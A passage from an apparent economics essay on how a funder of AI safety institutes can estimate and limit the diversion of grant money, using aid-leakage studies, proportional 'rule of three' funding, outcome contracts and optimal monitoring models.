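| Programme | Share that reached schools (%) |
|---|---|
| Ghana, 1998 | 51 |
| Tanzania, 1998 | 43 |
| Uganda, 1995 | 22 |
| Zambia, 2001, fixed grant per school | 90 |
| Zambia, 2001, grants at officials' discretion | 24 |

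The five results average 46 percent. A donor to a sixth programme of this kind could start from that average, but would have to treat almost any figure between 20 and 90 percent as plausible. The results also differ in quality, since the Ghanaian survey relied on people's memories and the Tanzanian one covered only 45 schools. A safety funder does not have even five such measurements, so it has to choose its prior largely by judgement.

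Suppose the funder's prior for a new testing institute is 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. In other words, it thinks there are about two chances in three that θ lies between 45 and 75 percent. It then pays an outside accountant to reconstruct the institute's spending from payroll and invoices, and the accountant arrives at 90 percent. From experience, the funder knows that such estimates have a typical error of 15 points. If both uncertainties roughly follow a bell curve, the new estimate is

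prior + w × (signal − prior), where w = s²/(s² + e²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is the typical error of the signal. If both are 15 points, w is one half and the new estimate is 60 + ½ × 30 = 75 percent. The remaining standard deviation is s√(1 − w), or about 11 points, so there is a two-in-three chance that θ lies between 64 and 86 percent. The funder should consider this whole range when choosing a grant, because uncertainty about θ can change which grant is best.

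The next table shows what the same signal of 90 percent is worth when it is more or less accurate.

| Typical error of the signal (points) | New estimate of θ (%) | Two chances in three that θ lies between (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87 | 82 and 92 |
| 15 | 75 | 64 and 86 |
| 30 | 66 | 53 and 79 |

A second estimate of 90 percent, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise the figure from 75 to 80 percent. If the second accountant relied on the same falsified payroll, the figure should stay at 75. If an institute that siphons money can produce exactly the same paperwork as an honest one, the paperwork provides no evidence and the figure should stay at 60.

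### Averages from other places

A published leakage rate can be badly wrong for a new grant. In Zambia, the same survey of 182 schools covered two programmes that ran in the same year, but 90 percent of the fixed grants arrived and only 24 percent of the discretionary ones did. Reinikka and Svensson point out that school officials understood the fixed grant well, which presumably made it harder to withhold.

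Rates also vary within a single programme. In Uganda, 83 percent of the variation in the share received was between schools in the same district, and schools in richer communities got more. Rates can change quickly, too. After the survey, the government began publishing its transfers in newspapers and required schools to post notices of what they received. An initial assessment by Reinikka and Svensson found that around 90 percent was arriving by 1999, so the earlier estimate of 13 percent was by then too low by a factor of seven.

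The offshore estimates depend just as much on the choice of countries. When Andersen and colleagues extended their sample to 46 countries, including some that relied less on aid, the leakage rate fell to about 4 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. It rose to about 15 percent when they kept only the seven most aid-dependent countries. They warn that their main estimate is a poor guide to aid in general, since the 22 countries it covers received only about a tenth of what the World Bank paid out.

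Even a precise estimate of θ from one setting leaves the funder with a wide prior for another. The funder should base the width of that prior on how much θ varies between settings, not on the margin of error in any one study.

An average diversion rate can mislead even about the recipient it describes, because the next dollar may not go where earlier ones went. A tracking survey measures what share of all the money arrived. The offshore study comes closer to estimating what happens to additional money, because it measures how deposits change when aid changes, but it covers only diversion that ends up in a haven.

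### Recipients chosen because they looked honest

Suppose the funder assesses ten institutes and picks the one with the highest estimated θ. As before, the prior for each is 60 percent with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each signal has a typical error of 15 points. On average, the chosen institute will have a signal of about 93 percent and a true θ of about 76 percent. This gap can arise even if nobody lies, because the chosen institute is probably better than most but its signal has probably also erred in its favour. A funder that expected 93 percent and later finds 76 percent may wrongly conclude that the grant corrupted the institute.

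If all the signals are equally accurate, the institute with the best signal is still the best choice, though the funder should expect less of it than the signal suggests. If their accuracy differs, the ranking can change, so the funder should correct its estimates before comparing them. For example, a signal of 85 percent with a typical error of 5 points implies a θ of about 82 percent, while a signal of 90 percent with a typical error of 15 points implies only 75.

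Recipients can also learn what funders look for. Some donors bypass corrupt governments and pay non-governmental organisations (NGOs) instead, but Bourguignon and Platteau warn that these may be shells that officials set up to capture the money. They cite a press report from Benin, where the number of NGOs quickly grew into the thousands, many of them existing only on paper. Once a sign of honesty attracts money, dishonest applicants have a reason to acquire it, and it becomes less informative. In the example, if the typical error doubled from 15 to 30 points, a signal of 90 percent would imply a θ of 66 percent instead of 75. The Ugandan school records were useful partly because no funding depended on them. If the government had based grants on them, schools would have had a reason to alter them.

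## Tying the next grant to results

A funder that can measure output may not need to estimate θ. An institute that siphons off half of its grant produces less, so a funder that bases the next grant on results will cut that grant without knowing why the results were poor. The funder doesn't need the recipient's accounts, but it does need a good measure of output and a recipient that cares about future grants.

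### The rule of three

Navascués and Budroni propose such a scheme for theoretical research, where they consider project proposals worthless because nobody can plan a discovery. Each recipient i has a productivity function gᵢ that neither the funder nor the recipient knows. They assume only that a recipient without money produces nothing, that more money never reduces output, and that returns are concave. The funder hands out its budget X in rounds of several years. After each round it measures everyone's output on one scale and sets the next grants in proportion:

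next xᵢ = X · gᵢ / (g₁ + … + g_N).

They call this the rule of three, after the schoolbook method for working out proportions.

Consider again the careful institute with a θ of 0.8 and the leaky one with a θ of 0.4, each producing √y from the money that gets through. The funder does not know these rates, so it starts by splitting its $90 million equally. In the first round the careful institute produces 6 units and the leaky one 4.2, and the rule then gives these grants:

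| Round | Careful ($ million) | Leaky ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 37.3 |
| 3 | 56.4 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 58.2 | 31.8 |
| 5 | 59.1 | 30.9 |
| Eventually | 60 | 30 |

The final split is the one a funder would choose if it knew both pass-through rates. This holds for any fixed diversion rates, as long as every recipient's output follows a power function with the same exponent α.

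The grants converge because of diminishing returns. A recipient with above-average output per dollar gets a larger grant next time, and its output per dollar then falls towards the average. The larger grant does not reduce the recipient's total output, so its output per dollar cannot fall below the old average in one round. The gap between the highest and lowest output per dollar therefore shrinks every round, and Navascués and Budroni prove that it shrinks exponentially fast. The result requires that every recipient starts with some money and that returns diminish from the first dollar.

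### How close the rule gets to the best split

The rule of three equalises average output per dollar, while the best split equalises the marginal return. For power functions with the same exponent, the marginal return is the same fraction of the average for everyone, so the two splits coincide. With other functions they can differ widely. Suppose the two institutes find flaws according to 1 − e^(−y/20), as in an earlier example. The best split of $90 million gives the careful institute $41.5 million and the leaky one $48.5 million, but the rule of three settles at about $60 million and $30 million, which loses about 5 percent of the output. The rule keeps rewarding the careful institute for flaws that were easy to find, although further money would now do more at the other.

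Navascués and Budroni prove that the rule's final split always yields at least half of the best possible output. Here is a shorter proof than theirs. Let c be the output per dollar that all recipients share under the rule, so total output is cX. Under the best split, recipients that get no more than they do under the rule also produce no more, so together they produce at most cX. Recipients that get more produce at most c per dollar, because returns diminish, so together they also produce at most cX. The best possible output is therefore at most 2cX.

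An extreme example shows that no better guarantee is possible. One recipient produces one unit from any grant, however small, and the other produces one unit per million dollars, with no diminishing returns. With a budget of just under $1 million, the best policy gives the first recipient a few dollars and the second the rest, which produces almost two units. But the first recipient has the higher output per dollar even when it receives the whole budget, so the rule of three ends up giving it everything, and total output is one unit.

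Real cases may be much less extreme. The fitted curves for the six Austrian prize-winners gave 184 papers under an equal split and 225 under the best split. The rule of three gives 213, or 95 percent of the maximum. With €100 million, it gives 861 papers out of a possible 886. All these totals come from the fitted curves, which Navascués and Budroni offer only as an illustration, so they do not show that real scientists have such curves.

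They also simulated the six researchers with random variation in output of up to 12.5 or 50 percent, and compared the rule with a more ambitious method that estimates each marginal return from the last two rounds. Without random variation, that method approaches the true optimum. But if a grant changes by only 1 percent and output happens to rise by 20 percent, the estimated return is enormous. Even with the smaller variation, the rule of three did slightly better after five or six rounds than a version of this method that filters out absurd estimates. With four-year rounds, the rule took 12 years to bring average output above 90 percent of the maximum, and a safety funder's problems may have changed by then.

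### Rewarding past funding as well as output

Funders often treat earlier grants as a merit in themselves. Navascués and Budroni cite an Austrian application form that asks for the amounts of past grants, and say that theoretical physicists increasingly believe such a record helps. This is thin evidence of how funders decide, but the consequences would be serious if funders do reward past grants. Navascués and Budroni model the practice by making the next grant proportional to output multiplied by the previous grant.

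Suppose two identical groups have square-root returns and one starts with a grant 10 percent larger. Under the rule of three, its lead shrinks to about 5 percent in the next round and eventually disappears. If the funder also rewards the previous grant, the lead grows to 15 percent in the next round. The larger grant is twice the smaller one after five rounds and about 240 times the smaller one after ten, and eventually the group that started ahead holds the entire budget. If one of 100 identical groups held the entire budget, total output would be a tenth of what an equal split would produce, and the fraction would be smaller with more groups.

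### Holding results back

A recipient might try to cheat the rule of three by saving up results and reporting them all at once. Navascués and Budroni show that this does not benefit the recipient in the long run. They consider one recipient among many, so that its next grant is a constant λ times its reported output.

Suppose the next grant is 4√y million dollars when the recipient spends y million on research. An honest recipient's grant settles at $16 million a round, since 4√16 = 16. If the recipient reports only half of its results in one round, it gets $8 million, from which it produces results worth another $11.3 million. It then reports these with the results it held back and gets $19.3 million. The two grants total $27.3 million, compared with $32 million under honest reporting. When returns diminish, uneven funding produces less research than steady funding of the same total, so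 the recipient loses more from the smaller grant than it gains from the larger one. Holding back results also risks someone else publishing them first.

The proof assumes that output depends only on the current grant, with no randomness. It also assumes that the funder makes everyone spend the whole grant on research by the end of each round, but a funder that cannot see spending cannot enforce this.

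### Recipients that siphon under the rule of three

Adding siphoning to the rule gives a result that is not in Navascués and Budroni's paper. Suppose a recipient cares only about the money it siphons off, and values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars now, where δ is below 1. If it spends y on research, its output is A·y^α and its next grant is λA·y^α.

Spending one more dollar on research costs the recipient a dollar today and raises its next grant by λαA·y^(α−1). It therefore increases its spending until

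δ · λαA·y^(α−1) = 1.

Once the grants have settled, each grant x equals λA·y^α, so the condition becomes δα·x/y = 1, or

y/x = δα.

The recipient passes on a share δα of its grant to research. If δ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, it passes on 45 percent and siphons off the other 55 percent. It keeps some of the money partly because it values future grants less than money now, and partly because research has diminishing returns. With an α of 0.5, cutting research spending by 1 percent reduces its output and next grant by only half a percent. If α were 0.9 and δ stayed the same, it would pass on 81 percent.

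If one recipient siphons money while many others are honest, it loses funding. In the example with an honest grant of $16 million, the siphoner's grant falls to $7.2 million, of which it spends $3.2 million on research. The money it loses goes to the others. But if all recipients siphon in the same way, none loses funding, because the rule only compares them with one another. Each still gets $16 million and spends $7.2 million of it on research. Total output is then √0.45, or 67 percent, of the honest level. The funder would not notice, since it does not know what honest recipients could have produced.

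The incentive is weaker still when there are few recipients. If a recipient with half the budget raises its output by 1 percent, its grant grows by only half a percent, because its output is half of the total that the funder divides by. With N identical recipients, each taking the others' spending as given, the share passed on is δα(1 − 1/N).

| Recipients | Share of each grant passed on (%) | Output relative to honest recipients (%) |
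|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 47 |
| 5 | 36 | 60 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 64 |
| Very many | 45 | 67 |

A funder that has only one recipient and always spends its full budget gives that recipient no incentive. It could create one by holding back money after poor results, but this never happens under the rule of three.

The value of δ also depends on the funder. If grants are annual, a recipient that discounts by 5 percent a year has a δ of 0.95 and passes on 47 percent. If they last four years, its δ is 0.81 and it passes on 41 percent. The recipient will also discount for the chance that there is no next grant. AidData notes that many donors backed out of commitments to partner countries after the 2008 financial crisis. If the recipient thinks the scheme has only a 70 percent chance of continuing, a δ of 0.9 falls to 0.63 and it passes on about 32 percent. It siphons off everything in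 a round that it knows is the last.

Steeper rewards would reduce siphoning. If the next grant were proportional to output raised to the power 1.5, recipients in a large group would pass on 67.5 percent. But steeper rewards also magnify differences between recipients, including differences due to luck. If one recipient is twice as productive as another, its grant is four times as large under the rule of three, and would be 64 times as large under the steeper reward.

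These numbers describe the worst kind of recipient. One that also values the research, or its reputation for good work, would pass on more.

### Contracts that pay for outcomes

A funder can use the rule of three without knowing anything about the recipients, but one that knows something about their preferences can write a contract for a particular result. In *Contracting for Aid*, Azam and Laffont (2003) tie aid to how much the poor consume, so a government that takes too much from the poor gets less aid.

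Tying aid to results is difficult because governments care about the poor to different degrees and have reason to hide how much. In the model Isopi and Mattesini describe in *Should Aid Reward Good Outcomes*, the contract may have to deny aid to governments that care less to make the others reveal their true preferences.

For example, suppose a caring government needs $4 million of aid to reach a consumption target, because it pays much of the cost itself, and an indifferent one needs $9 million. The donor values reaching the target at $10 million in either country but cannot tell the governments apart. If it offers $9 million, both accept, the caring government gets $5 million more than it needed, and the donor gains $1 million in each country. If it offers $4 million, only the caring government accepts and the donor gains $6 million, an average of $3 million per country. The donor therefore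 gains more from the lower offer, which excludes the indifferent government, whose poor may need the most help. Offering a choice of targets can reduce this conflict, but the caring government will still choose the less demanding terms if they leave it better off.

Results also depend on luck. Suppose a recipient gains $1 million by siphoning, and its chance of a good result is 60 percent if it is honest and 40 percent if it siphons. Since siphoning lowers the chance of a good result by only 20 percentage points, the next grant must be worth at least $5 million more to the recipient after a good result than after a bad one to deter siphoning.

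Isopi and Mattesini work out how harsh such a contract should be when a local elite can secretly divert money from a project that runs over three periods. In their model, aid should always depend on the latest result. A donor that cares a lot about the country, relative to the cost of aid and the elite's temptation to divert it, should reduce aid after a bad result but not stop it. A donor that cares less should stop aid altogether, and would impose a fine if it could. The donor should consider the project's whole history in some cases and only the latest result in others.

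This works only if the elite has a large enough stake in the project. In the model, if the elite receives 20 percent of the output and honesty raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 percent, the extra share it can divert must be below 10 percent of output. Isopi and Mattesini also assume that the donor keeps its word after a bad result.

### Why a caring funder forgives bad results

Donors find it hard to keep such a promise. Svensson, in *When is foreign aid policy credible*, argues that aid partly follows the needs of the poor, and that recipients who expect this have little incentive to help the poor themselves. He reports that preliminary econometric work supports the hypothesis. In his two-period model, as Isopi and Mattesini describe it, a donor divides aid between two countries and ties it to their efforts at reform. After the countries have made their choices and chance has affected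 the results, the donor wants to give more to whichever country is in greater need. The countries expect this, so they make less effort. In another version of the work, Svensson describes this as a time-consistency problem, because the donor would no longer want to carry out the contract when it came due.

A safety funder has the same problem if it cares about results. Suppose two institutes work on separate dangers, and the value of the work on each danger is the square root of the total spent on it so far. In the first round, one institute spends $16 million on its work, while the other siphons off money and spends only $4 million. The funder has $20 million for a final round and believes that all of it will be spent as intended this time. Its best choice is to give $4 million to the first institute and $16 million to the second, which brings total spending on each danger to $20 million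 but gives the institute that siphoned off money four times as much as the honest one. Reversing the two grants would punish the second institute, but it would also reduce the total value by 5 percent, and the funder gains nothing from punishment at that stage.

Economists have proposed several remedies for this problem. Blouin and Pallage (2007), in *Addressing the Food Aid Curse*, study the most difficult case, a humanitarian agency that will always feed people who are starving. In their model, rulers take everything their farmers produce and decide how many of the farmers to feed. A ruler who expects the agency to step in lets his people go hungry and keeps the food. The agency could prevent much of this by committing to help only some of the time, but it would not keep that commitment once a famine came.

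Blouin and Pallage suggest that the agency instead give a regular gift to every ruler who feeds his people. If one ruler breaks the agreement, the agency still feeds his people that year, but afterward spends its whole budget in the other countries. This threat is credible only if those countries can use all the money. In the model they can, because their rulers then starve as many of their own people as the agency can afford to feed. The gift can be small if rulers are patient. If feeding the farmers takes half of a country's output and rulers discount the future by 10 percent a year, the model's formula gives a gift of 3.6 percent of output. At a discount of 50 percent, the gift rises to about 21 percent.

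They add that donors with less urgent aims have an easier option, because they can replace a badly behaved recipient with a well-behaved one. A safety funder could likewise keep a list of other projects that are nearly as good, so it would lose little by cutting off a grantee. This is harder when only one organisation has the staff or access to do the work.

Other proposals concern the donor's own incentives. Sraieb, in *Moral Hazard and Reputation in Development Assistance*, blames the failure of conditions on donors who give in to constant pressure to pay out, and examines when they benefit from building a reputation for firmness. Candel-Sánchez (2014), in *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness*, proposes transfers to the donor that depend on policy, and argues that such sanctions can make the donor's conditions credible. Berlinschi (2014) recommends contracts with one stage and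 a possible but uncertain renewal, because a recipient has little reason to perform if it is sure of either renewal or rejection. The rule of three also helps, because it divides a fixed budget by formula and gives money lost by one recipient to another, although the funder can always abandon the formula.

### Grants and prizes

Economists who study innovation distinguish push programmes, such as grants, which pay for research inputs, from pull programmes, such as prizes, which pay for success. *Push or Pull* (Rietzke and Chen, 2016) shows that a funder who cannot see the researcher's effort can do best by offering no prize, even when success is the only sign of that effort.

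In this model, success requires both investment, such as equipment, and effort, and each makes the other more productive. The funder can observe the investment but not the effort. Researchers know their chances of success better than the funder does, and those who succeed also benefit from other sources, such as sales of the new technology. The funder can offer a grant that depends on the investment, a prize for success, or both.

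Suppose a researcher would gain $2 million from the market if she succeeded, and that making an effort costs her $0.8 million. With poor equipment, effort gives her a 20 percent chance of success, worth $0.4 million, so she makes no effort. With good equipment the chance is 50 percent, worth $1 million, and she makes the effort without any prize. A $2 million prize would also motivate her with the poor equipment. But a researcher with an 80 percent chance of success would have made the effort anyway, and would collect an average of $1.6 million from the same prize. If the funder cannot tell the two kinds of researcher apart and many are of the second kind, it may do better to pay for equipment.

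This depends on the funder being able to verify the investment and on the recipient having an outside reward for success. Rietzke and Chen suggest that a better job later or an intrinsic interest in the work could replace market profit as that reward, and a scientist who wants to publish a good safety paper may well fit their model. A recipient that values only siphoned money does not fit it. Such a recipient gains nothing from success unless the funder pays for success, so buying it computers gives it no reason to use them for safety.

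Repeated grants can combine the two approaches. Rietzke and Chen cite Maurer and Scotchmer's argument that grantees work hard because they want the next grant, which therefore acts as a prize for the work done under the last one. Unlike an ordinary prize, a grant also pays for work in advance, so an institute without savings can take part. The formula δα shows how incomplete this incentive can be for a recipient that cares only about money.

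### When output is noisy, slow or easy to fake

An institute can work honestly for years and find nothing, because the problem was hard or because the AI system it tested was safe. Under the rule of three, an institute that produces nothing in one round gets no money for the next, and it can never recover. The noise in Navascués and Budroni's simulations was too mild to cause this, since it never cut anyone's output by more than half.

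The funder can base grants on the average output of the last three rounds, so that one round without results does not end an institute's funding. With a δ of 0.9 and an α of 0.5, recipients in a large group would then pass on 41 percent instead of 45, because part of their reward comes later. The funder can instead guarantee a minimum grant. If a fifth of every grant does not depend on results, the share passed on falls from 45 to 36 percent. Either protection seems worth the reduction when honest institutes often have nothing to report.

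Noise also makes contracts with bonuses more expensive. In the earlier example, siphoning $1 million lowered the chance of a good result by 20 percentage points, so the bonus had to be worth $5 million to deter it. If siphoning the same amount lowers the chance by only 5 points, the bonus has to be worth $20 million, which most safety funders could not afford.

Fixed costs cause a different problem, since the rule of three relies on concave returns. Suppose two identical institutes each siphon off the first $10 million of any grant and produce √(x − 10) from a grant of $x million. With a budget of $36 million, equal grants of $18 million would give a total output of 5.7. But if one institute gets slightly more money than the other, its output rises by a larger percentage than its grant did, so its lead grows from round to round. Eventually it receives the whole budget, and total output falls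 to 5.1. The rule is safe in this example only if the budget is above $40 million.

Slow results weaken the incentive because the recipient values a later grant less. If it takes eight years to learn whether a safety method works, a recipient that discounts future grants by 5 percent a year passes on only 33 percent. Judging the work earlier means relying on expert opinion. Navascués and Budroni concede that experts take time to accept unusual ideas, so their scheme may discourage original research. They suggest moving researchers who strongly divide the experts to a separate programme, perhaps one that awards grants at random.

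Faking is the most serious problem, because it can make the rule of three favour the wrong recipients. Suppose a dollar spent on producing impressive but worthless results adds as much to measured output as four dollars of real research. A recipient that cares only about siphoned money would then do no research. With the same δ and α as before, it would spend 45 percent of its grant on faking and siphon off the rest. Its grant would be 1.8 times that of an equally capable honest institute. Without faking, its grant would be less than half the honest institute's. Navascués and Budroni say they have no solution for biased evaluation, beyond hoping that few scientists exploit it.

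Even honest recipients respond to what the funder measures. Rietzke and Chen cite work by Baker showing that pay should depend less on performance when the measure is only weakly related to what the funder wants, and work by Hölmstrom and Milgrom on how rewarding one task can draw effort away from another. An institute that earns money for each flaw it finds in an AI system may report many trivial flaws and neglect a dangerous one that would take a year to find. If the funder pays for systems that pass a safety test, the institute gains by making the test easier. The funder also cannot count the accidents that were prevented, though preventing them is the outcome that matters most.

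Paying for results is more promising where the funder can check them itself. For example, the funder could plant hidden flaws in a system and pay an institute based on how many it finds. The institute could not easily fake this result, and the funder would have it within weeks. But the test would measure only the ability to find the kinds of flaws that the funder already knows how to plant.

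## Deciding how much monitoring to pay for

A funder can often keep recipients more honest by hiring accountants, sending engineers to inspect the work, or placing one of its own staff at an institute. But the money for these checks comes out of the same budget as the grants, so the funder must decide both how large a grant to give each recipient and how much to spend on checking that recipient.

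### The last dollar spent on checks

Let mᵢ be what the funder spends on checking recipient i. The pass-through rate θᵢ(mᵢ) rises with this spending, but each further dollar raises it by less. Grants and spending on checks add up to the budget X.

One more dollar granted delivers θᵢ dollars to the purpose. One more dollar of checks raises the pass-through rate by θᵢ′(mᵢ) on the whole grant, and so delivers θᵢ′(mᵢ)·xᵢ. As with the split between recipients, these two amounts should be equal, unless checks are not worth buying at all:

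θᵢ′(mᵢ)·xᵢ = θᵢ(mᵢ) if mᵢ > 0, and θᵢ′(0)·xᵢ ≤ θᵢ(0) if mᵢ = 0.

The value of the recipient's work does not appear in this condition, because the grant and the checks both serve to get money to that work. Whatever total the funder sets aside for a recipient, it should divide it between the grant and the checks to maximise the amount that reaches the work. It then compares recipients as before, by equalising θᵢvᵢ′ across them.

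When nobody checks, the careful institute diverts 20 percent of its grant and the leaky one diverts 60 percent. Suppose that spending m million dollars on checks multiplies the diverted share at either institute by 5/(5 + m), so that $5 million halves it. If the funder sets aside $45 million for the leaky institute and spends $1 million of it on checks, diversion falls from 60 to 50 percent. Then $22 million of the remaining $44 million goes to safety work, compared with $18 million without checks. With the same $45 million set aside for the careful institute, spending $1 million on checks would add only about $0.7 million.

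Out of a $45 million budget for the leaky institute, the funder should spend $7.2 million on checks and grant the remaining $37.8 million. At that point, the last million spent on checks raises the pass-through rate by 2 percentage points, which delivers about $0.76 million, the same amount that another million of grant would deliver. With the same budget for the careful institute, the funder should spend $2.1 million on checks.

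The next table gives the best division of the whole $90 million, with and without checks.

| Careful / leaky ($ million) | v = √y, no checks | v = √y, with checks | v = −1/y, no checks | v = −1/y, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 60 / 30 | 42.9 / 37.8 | 37.3 / 52.7 | 39.1 / 41.3 |
| Checks | 0 / 0 | 2.1 / 7.2 | 0 / 0 | 1.8 / 7.7 |
| Reaches the purpose | 48 / 12 | 36.9 / 28.5 | 29.8 / 21.1 | 33.4 / 31.6 |

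In the first case, with square-root returns, checks raise total output by 10 percent and increase the leaky institute's grant. In the second, with stronger curvature, they reduce the remaining harm by 24 percent and shrink that grant. More money reaches the leaky institute's purpose in both cases. The careful institute's purpose loses money in the first case because checks make the leaky institute a better place to send it.

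Checks with a fixed price are worth more on large grants. In this example, the funder should not check the leaky institute if the budget for that institute is less than $3.3 million, or the careful one if its budget is less than $20 million. The value of a check also depends on how the recipient diverts money. A recipient with a ceiling of $9 million diverts nothing from a grant of that size, so a funder that knows the ceiling can keep the grant within it and avoid paying for an auditor.

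Funders rarely know how much a given amount of checking achieves. Bourguignon and Platteau found little research on this but describe a study by Christopher Kilby of 1,426 World Bank projects completed between 1981 and 1991. Supervision by Bank staff improved the projects' performance, and early supervision helped much more than late supervision. Lisa Chauvet and colleagues used the same data and concluded that more precise supervision helps most where the donor's and the recipient's interests differ most. Both studies measure project performance, which supervision can improve through good advice as well as by preventing theft.

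### Choosing aid shares and monitoring together

In *Aid allocation with optimal monitoring*, Bourguignon and Platteau extend their earlier work on aid to a donor that can pay for monitoring. The donor divides a fixed amount of aid T between two countries with equally many poor people. Country 1 has worse governance and poorer people than country 2. The donor chooses each country's share of the aid, sᵢ, and the fraction of that share to spend on monitoring, γᵢ. Of the money left after monitoring, a fraction λ leaks away. Leakage is lower when the country's own governance, βᵢ, is better and when the donor monitors more. If the poor had an income of wᵢ before the aid, they end up with

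zᵢ = wᵢ + sᵢT·Eᵢ, where Eᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)(1 − λ(βᵢ, γᵢ)).

Here Eᵢ is the share of each aid dollar that reaches the poor after leakage and the cost of monitoring. The donor first chooses the γᵢ that maximizes Eᵢ, then sets the aid shares so that another dollar does equal good in both countries. Because monitoring costs a fraction of the aid rather than a fixed sum, its best level does not depend on how poor a country is or how much aid it gets.

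Bourguignon and Platteau use the leakage formula λ = 1/(β + b√γ) in their simulations, where λ is the share of aid that leaks, γ is the share spent on monitoring, and b measures how well monitoring works. Suppose b is 5. A country with a β of 5 leaks 20 percent without monitoring. The donor should spend 1 percent of its aid on monitoring there, which raises the share that gets through, after leakage and monitoring costs, from 80 to 81 percent. A country with a β of 2 leaks 50 percent without monitoring. The donor should spend about 8 percent on monitoring there, which cuts leakage to 29 percent and raises the share that gets through from 50 to 65 percent.

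Bourguignon and Platteau prove that, for a wide class of leakage functions, the donor monitors the worse-governed country more, but leakage there is still higher. Reducing it to the level of a well-governed country would cost the donor more than it would save.

They then compare this policy with one that monitors neither country, or monitors both at the same low rate, no higher than the better-governed country needs. They believe most agencies now work roughly this second way, through routine reports by project managers. Switching to tailored monitoring has three main effects.

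The poor in the worse-governed country always gain from tailored monitoring. It improves aid delivery more in their country than in the other, so the donor chooses to raise their income relative to that of the poor in the better-governed country. The two groups' incomes cannot both fall, because the donor could have kept the old shares and made both groups better off. The group whose relative income rises must therefore gain.

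The poor in the better-governed country may lose from tailored monitoring. If the old uniform rate was already about right for their country, it hardly changes how much of each dollar reaches them, but the donor may now send some of their aid to the other country. In the simulations with a poverty aversion ε of 1, they lost at every income level that Bourguignon and Platteau tried for the other country, though they were still better off than with no aid.

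Better delivery in the worse-governed country can raise or lower that country's share of aid, because it has the same opposing substitution and income effects as better governance. Unless the donor's aversion to poverty is very low, the share falls if the country's poor start below a certain income and rises if they start above it. With an ε of 3, the simulated shares barely changed. A recipient's share of the budget is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy has advanced the funder's purpose.

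Tailored monitoring can also bring money to a country that received nothing before, since some countries are worth funding only if they are monitored. The elites lose in both countries, but the only resistance the model includes is that they somewhat relax their own discipline over aid projects. Donors might also prefer to treat countries equally, especially if a country's bad governance has historical causes that its present rulers cannot control.

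Bourguignon and Platteau's donor lacks full control but knows each country's governance and exactly how much leakage a dollar of monitoring prevents. A safety funder does not know this about its recipients, so it may monitor an institute too little or too much. In the earlier example, the funder has $45 million for each institute. If it checked the leaky institute only as much as it should check the careful one, 13 percent less money would reach the leaky institute's purpose than with the best level of checks. Checking the careful institute as if it were leaky would reduce the money reaching its purpose by 6 percent. If the funder thinks an institute is equally likely to be either kind, it gets the most money through on average by spending $5 million on checks. This is slightly more than the average of the best amounts for a careful institute ($2.1 million) and a leaky one ($7.2 million).

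### Why diversion can rise when a recipient improves

*Optimal management of transfers* (Bourguignon and Platteau, 2018) shows that a recipient that becomes more honest may divert more money, because the donor responds by relaxing its checks too much.

In this model, the recipient chooses the share y of a transfer to divert. It gains y but bears a cost of βy², where β is its own discipline: its conscience, its self-control, or the sanctions that its community would impose. The donor can prove the diversion with probability (by)², where b now stands for the intensity of monitoring, and then imposes a punishment γ. The expected punishment is γb²y², or φy², where φ = γb² measures the donor's discipline. The recipient therefore maximises y − (β + φ)y², which gives

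y = 1/(2(β + φ)).

Only total discipline, β + φ, matters to the recipient. The donor's discipline, φ, costs money, so the donor always reduces it when β rises. Surprisingly, φ can fall by more than β rises.

This happens because punishment also hurts the donor, for example through lawsuits or a reputation for harshness. Stricter discipline offsets part of its own cost by leaving less fraud to punish. This saving is large when the donor relies heavily on punishment. As the recipient's own discipline improves and the donor relaxes, the saving shrinks and further discipline becomes less worthwhile, so the donor may let total discipline fall.

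Suppose, for example, that the aid equals the poor's own income and that the donor's cost per unit of aid is proportional to φ^1.5/(β + φ). The next table gives the donor's best policy when the cost is scaled so that a recipient with no discipline of its own diverts 20 percent.

| Recipient's own discipline (β) | Donor's discipline (φ) | Total | Share diverted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 20 |
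| 0.5 | 1.64 | 2.14 | 23 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.39 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 3.18 | 16 |

As the recipient's own discipline, β, increases, diversion first rises, and it falls below its starting level only after β passes 2. The donor is still better off, because it saves more on monitoring and punishment than it loses to the extra diversion. But anyone who judged recipients' discipline by the share they divert would wrongly conclude that a recipient with a β of 1 had less of it than one with a β of 0.

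The paradox arises only if the recipient's own discipline starts out weak and the donor's cost does not rise too steeply with the discipline the donor imposes. Bourguignon and Platteau write the cost as proportional to φ^k/(β + φ)^(2p), which makes the second condition k < 2p + 1. The example meets it, with k = 1.5 and p = 0.5. They argue that this condition is not unduly restrictive, but nobody seems to have good data on the cost of monitoring and punishment, so it is hard to say how often real funders meet it.

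The recipient can also refuse the money. Applications, meetings and reports take work, and strict discipline can make a grant not worth accepting. If the donor is already as strict as the recipient will tolerate, it can only relax by exactly as much as the recipient improves, so diversion stays the same. Bourguignon and Platteau also found in an earlier version, *Optimal Discipline in Donor-Recipient Relationships* (2013), that for some shapes of the cost function the donor does best with no monitoring at all.

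In their 2025 model, Bourguignon and Platteau avoid the paradox by assuming that extra monitoring reduces the effect of further monitoring more than it reduces the effect of the country's governance. Leakage then always falls as governance improves. Their 2021 paradox about rewarding better governance remains, and tailored monitoring makes it more likely, because it can then occur when the donor is less averse to poverty. In *Aid allocation*, Bourguignon and Platteau (2022) had been more hopeful, concluding that with monitoring and sanctions, a donor that cares enough about poverty can reward better governance with a larger share. The 2022 model charges monitoring to the donor instead of deducting it from the aid, which may partly explain the difference.

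### When the only penalty is losing future grants

A safety funder usually cannot fine a recipient, and often the harshest penalty available is to stop funding them. That threat deters misuse only to the extent that the recipient wants more grants.

Suppose a recipient gets a grant of x every year and can siphon off a share σ. The funder audits it with probability p, and an audit proves the siphoning with probability q. If the funder finds proof, it never funds the recipient again. An honestly used grant is worth r·x to the recipient, net of the cost of doing the work. This value might come from overheads, reputation, or an interest in the research. The recipient values a dollar next year at δ dollars now.

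Siphoning once brings in σx. It also risks losing all future grants, which are worth δrx/(1 − δ) today. The recipient stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p·q·δrx/(1 − δ) ≥ σx, or p ≥ σ(1 − δ)/(qδr).

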